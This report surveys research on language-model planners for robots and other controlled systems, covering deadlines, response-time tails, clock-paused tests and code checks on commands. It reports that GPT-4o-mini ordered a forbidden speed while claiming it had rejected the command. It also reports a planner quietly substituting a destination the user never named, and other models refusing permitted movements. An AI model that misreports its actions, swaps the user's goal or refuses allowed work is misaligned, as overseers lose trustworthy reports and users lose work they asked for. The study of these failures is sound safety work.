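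They specified the selector before the analysis. For each mode, it predicts J plus a 10,000-point penalty if the mode misses a deadline. It uses ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of inputs while keeping the weights small. The inputs included the deadline, the forecast noise and the tightness of the import cap. To test the selector on unfamiliar conditions, they trained it on three levels of stress and applied it to the fourth.

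| How the mode was chosen | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Learned selector, as specified in advance | 90.7 |
| Learned selector, after removing modes that miss the deadline | 29.0 |
| Search if its 5.5 seconds fit the deadline, otherwise sequential | 28.7 |

The first selector's regret, the gap in J between its chosen mode and the best mode, was no lower than that of always using sequential mode, which works out to about 90.1. Removing the modes that were too slow to meet the deadline cut the regret by two thirds. A one-line rule with no learning did just as well, so the improvement came from respecting the deadline.

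The first selector never chose search, and one likely reason is how it handled the 10,000-point penalty. Ridge regression keeps weights small, so it underestimates large effects. If the researchers standardised the inputs, as is usual, a selector trained on 108 scenarios would estimate the penalty at only about 92% of its true size and rate search about 420 points worse than it should in scenarios with plenty of time. Search led sequential mode by only 273 points in the five-seed comparison, so an error of that size would hide that advantage. Keeping the deadline as a separate yes-or-no test avoids this problem.

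Both better results come from analyses that de Curtò and de Zarzà added after seeing the data, so they need confirmation on new scenarios. The experiment also provides no evidence that learning helps when every mode meets the deadline. In the 72 scenarios where that happened, the selector averaged 18.5 points worse than always using search. A selector with better inputs might still beat the rule. With the existing inputs, an optimistic estimate of the lowest possible regret is 18.1, which leaves only about 10 points to gain.

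### Why average delays mislead

The assumed planning times leave out the wait for the language model. De Curtò and de Zarzà measured that wait separately, on a server they shared with other users. For Llama, the median wait was 2.46 seconds, but one call in twenty took at least 23.68 seconds.

If each planning event had to wait for such a call, the gate would no longer have zero late events. The median call alone takes longer than the 2-second deadline. With a 4-second deadline, the two-candidate search and a median call together take 5.21 seconds, which is too long. With an 8-second deadline, a full search and a median call take 7.96 seconds, so almost half of the plans would be late.

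If slow calls occur independently, a delay that affects 5% of calls has a 37% chance of happening at least once in a day with nine calls. The 95th percentile is a rough estimate, because it depends on the three slowest of 60 calls and on how busy the server was.

A 24-second delay would hardly matter for requests sent once an hour, and de Curtò and de Zarzà say that their deadlines are not based on real operations. Delay matters much more when a robot works beside a person. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) measured how long language models took to handle a command for a humanoid robot. Of the three cloud models, GPT-4o-mini had the shortest median delay (4.4 seconds) but the longest 95th percentile (13.0 seconds), so choosing by median would favor the model with the worst delays. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the longest median (5.9 seconds) but the shortest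 95th percentile (8.5 seconds). All three were far too slow for the rule that the robot must stop within half a second if its camera disconnects.

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a stricter gate for choosing a robot's model. It compares the deadline with the 95th percentile of the whole delay, from the newest camera image to the plan's arrival at the controller. Engineers measure this delay on the robot's own hardware and fix the deadline beforehand, so that they can't adjust it to make a preferred model pass.

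A model can miss a deadline even when the deadline is set to its slowest measured response time. In *Agentic Driving Coach*, Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) timed three Llama 3 models 300 times each, then used each model's worst time as its deadline in a simulation where the model coaches a learner driver. The models still missed some deadlines, partly because the rest of the program competed for computing time and new requests arrived every tenth of a second. This method also sets the deadline without considering how soon the driver needs the advice. The largest model's worst time was 613 milliseconds, in which a car at 18 metres per second travels 11 metres, and whether that is soon enough depends on the distance to the junction.

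The smallest model was the fastest, with a worst time of 186 milliseconds, but its instructions were so poor that the car drove past the stop sign. Whether an instruction arrives on time is therefore separate from whether it is correct.

No measurement can rule out a slow response, so the system needs a fallback while it waits. Prahlad and colleagues suggest emergency braking or pulling over. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) uses a language model to tune the scheduling of computing tasks for self-driving vehicles. While waiting for the model, its system keeps the last approved settings or returns to a default. The model's response time was 4.3 seconds at the 95th percentile, so it adjusts the settings only occasionally and never handles individual tasks.

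### Tests that stop the clock

In many evaluations, the model's delay does not affect the result. Berman and colleagues paused their robot simulator during every model call, and *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes that other recent tests of robot agents do the same. Success in such a test is evidence that a plan works, but not that the model would have produced it in time. A real robot must either stall until the model responds or keep moving based on an old observation, as *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) explains.

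*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a running clock affects models' performance on 50 web tasks and games, such as bidding in a live auction. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the clock stopped for it and 14% when the clock kept running. Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 70% to 24%. The best of the 12 models in the main test completed 44% with the clock running.

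Tang and colleagues found that more reasoning helped all six models they tested when the clock was stopped, but sometimes hurt when it was running. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 42% to 58% with the clock stopped and fell from 16% to 8% with it running. In a board game with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 12.5 seconds checking its first move and lost its turn.

Pausing the environment can also reverse a ranking. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from ready-made options in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when the games paused. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

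Pan and colleagues also distinguish response time from the age of an action, which is the time from the observation to the moment the action takes effect. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the board state. The model took 824 milliseconds to respond, but the snake moves every 667 milliseconds, so it had already moved and the turn killed it. On a feeder, the age of a plan would include the time customers need to read the message and switch something off.

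A planner can save time by making some decisions early. *RA-RT* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lets a planner queue the robot's next action while the current one is still under way, along with a condition for starting it, such as the gripper holding the cup. Code checks the condition and starts the action within 4 milliseconds, compared with about 1.4 seconds for a new model call. This works only when the planner already knows the details of the next action. Where to put the cup, for example, may depend on a picture that the camera hasn't taken yet.

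### Checking commands before robots receive them

Knowing the rules and obeying them are separate matters for a planner, and Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, designed an experiment to tell them apart. In their system, a language model (GPT-5.4-mini) proposes a plan, and ordinary code called the Robot Orchestrator decides whether each command may go to a robot. Immediately before sending a command, the code checks that:

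1. the robot has the skill that the command names;
2. the details, such as the destination, are valid and match the request;
3. the step is the next one that the workflow allows;
4. the robot's current state meets the requirements for the step;
5. any value that becomes available only during the mission exists and is valid.

The fifth check matters when one robot depends on another. In the simulated missions, a drone searches for an injured person and a wheeled rover drives to the position that the drone reports. The drone hasn't yet reported that position when the planner writes the plan.

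Liu and colleagues compared four conditions on 20 missions, eight of which contained a deliberate fault. They repeated the comparison with software stand-ins for a humanoid and a four-legged robot.

| Condition | What the planner receives | Code checks each command | Invalid commands, drone and rover | Invalid commands, humanoid and quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-only | No list of skills | No | 53% | 94% |
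| Skill-list | The skills and places available | No | 23% | 29% |
| RO-prompt | The same, plus the workflow rules | No | 23% | 26% |
| RO | The same as RO-prompt | Yes | 0% | 0% |

With the drone and rover, giving the planner a list of skills raised the share of steps that used real skills with valid details from 51% to 96%. Adding the workflow rules to the prompt did little or nothing more to reduce invalid commands, and only the checks in code eliminated them.

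In the drone and rover missions without enforced checks, all eight faulty commands were sent, and six of them moved a robot. The navigation software happened to reject the other two. Robots marked as unavailable received commands, and one rover kept driving towards a destination outside the permitted area until the mission's 300-second limit.

The planner in the RO condition could revise a rejected plan once, so better plans might explain part of the difference. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues sent identical plans for the humanoid and quadruped through both conditions. Nine of 35 commands were invalid without the checks, and none were invalid with them.

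The 0% follows from the design, because every injected fault broke a rule that the code enforces. The checks also blocked none of the 12 ordinary missions, which is more informative. The 23% depends heavily on the choice of missions, since 40% of them contained a fault, so it is weak evidence of how often a planner would go wrong in normal use. It also includes faults that no prompt could have prevented, such as when the drone's reported position became corrupted after the planner had finished. Liu and colleagues ran only two trials on real robots, both without faults.

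Bajrami and colleagues found similar problems when they left safety rules to the language model. One rule limits the humanoid to 30% of its top speed when a person is within a metre. With a person 0.6 metres away, GPT-4o-mini ordered a movement at 50% but wrote that it had rejected the command. Claude Haiku 4.5 often made the opposite mistake, refusing to move at all when a slow movement was allowed. In a simulated version of the test, a larger local model, qwen3:30b, broke no rules but refused 62% of commands outright. Evaluations should therefore count unnecessary refusals as well as violations. For this rule, a line of code capping the speed at 30% would avoid both mistakes.

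### A valid command for the wrong destination

Better information can make a planner's mistakes harder to detect. Liu and colleagues asked a planner to send a red cube to the rooftop helipad, which the robots could not reach. Without a list of skills, the planner invented one. With the list, it chose a real skill but kept the impossible destination. Code can easily catch both errors. With the full information, the planner sent the robot to "dropoff", a real place that the request had not mentioned.

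That command is possible, and it could also be permitted and on time, but it is not what the user asked for. The planner had replaced an impossible request with a feasible one, much as a system does in objective substitution. A check of skills and places would pass the command, and a log would record a successful delivery.

The Robot Orchestrator used a rule that Liu and colleagues call request containment, which forbids the planner from replacing an object or destination the user named just to make the plan workable. If the request has no workable plan, the mission fails openly, and the user can choose a different place.

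Request containment protects only what the user names. A grid operator who asks for a higher voltage at the far end of a branch does not list the customers to contact, so the code has no names to compare. A strict comparison could also reject a harmless translation, for example if the user says "loading bay" and the robot's map calls the same place "dropoff". Liu and colleagues give the helipad case as an example and don't report how often planners make such swaps.

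### Failures that break no rule

A plan can also go wrong even when every step is possible and permitted. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a robot that slices raw chicken, cooks it, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Each step works, but the salad is unsafe, and no later step can fix it. The paper calls this a latent failure. An immediate failure, such as trying to chop a lettuce still in the fridge, stops the plan at once.

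SIMMER is a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, and it tracks hidden changes such as contamination. Six language models each wrote plans for 100 recipes. The share of plans with a latent failure ranged from 29% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 56% for GPT-5.4, and the share with an irreversible one ranged from 20% to 45%. Besides causing contamination, the models skipped steps that recipes leave unstated and left the stove on.

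Checking each step as it happens did not solve the problem. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans without any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole plan at once | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Receives feedback after every step (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Predicts the effects of each step before writing it | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

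Feedback after every step nearly eliminated immediate failures but increased latent ones. Lu and colleagues explain that the feedback does not reveal latent failures, and that the extra steps taken to correct other errors create more opportunities for them. Asking the model to predict the effects of each step worked much better, although almost half of the plans still failed somewhere.

Whether a failure is latent depends partly on what the checks cover. SIMMER's program can detect a contaminated board because its designers wrote rules for contamination. If a robot's executor refused to cut vegetables on a contaminated board, the same mistake would become an immediate failure. Passing a set of checks is therefore evidence only that a plan follows the rules in that set, and someone has to think of a hazard before they can write a rule for it.

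A similar failure could occur in the simulated feeder if a planner sent requests to the same households all afternoon. Each request would be possible, permitted and on time, but by hour 17 the households would be tired of them and might refuse when their help matters most. A check of individual requests would miss this unless it included a limit on how often each household may receive one.

### Feasible, safe and intended

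In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, the danger is easier to foresee. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that receives the instruction to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Here are some possible plans, including two that are not from their paper:

| Plan | Can the robot do it? | Is the child safe from the knife? | Is it what the person wanted? |
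|---|---|---|---|
| Put the knife on the table, within the child's reach | Yes | No | Only in part |
| Open the drawer, put the knife in and close it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Put the knife in the drawer without opening it | No | Yes | No |
| Put a spoon in the drawer and keep holding the knife | Yes | Yes | No |

The DESPITE benchmark contains 12,279 tasks of this kind. A plan is feasible if every step can be carried out in order and the final state meets the written goal. It is safe if it also triggers none of the dangers that the benchmark defines for the task. The planner is told that a child is near the table, but not that leaving a knife there is dangerous.

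A third measure, safety intention, deals with plans that don't work. The program assumes that every step succeeds and then checks whether the plan would have triggered a danger. A plan to put the knife in a closed drawer passes this test although it is not feasible. Despite its name, the measure describes the plan, not the model's motives, and it doesn't test whether the plan is what the user intended.

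Zhang and colleagues tested 23 language models from 2025 or earlier on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, the best planner, failed to produce a feasible plan for only 0.4% of them, but about 28% of its plans were feasible and dangerous. The 28% is not an injury rate, because some of the dangers are mild, such as adding salt to a dish without checking how salty it already is. It is also higher than it would be for the whole benchmark, because the tested tasks were harder.

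Across all the models, a simple product came close to the observed results:

share of safe plans ≈ share of feasible plans × safety intention

The same relation gives the share of plans that work and cause harm:

share of dangerous plans ≈ share of feasible plans × (1 − safety intention)

| Model | Feasible | Safety intention | Feasible but dangerous (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.3% |
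| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | 99.3% | 56.7% | 43% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% | 28% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 99.5% | 81.4% | 19% |

Among the 18 open models, from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, feasibility rose from 0.4% to 99.3%, while safety intention stayed between 38% and 57%. Better planning therefore produced more safe plans and more dangerous ones. Llama-3.2-3B caused almost no harm in the benchmark because almost none of its plans worked, and a feasibility check would have stopped nearly all of them, dangerous or not. The same check would let through almost every dangerous plan from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, because those plans are feasible.
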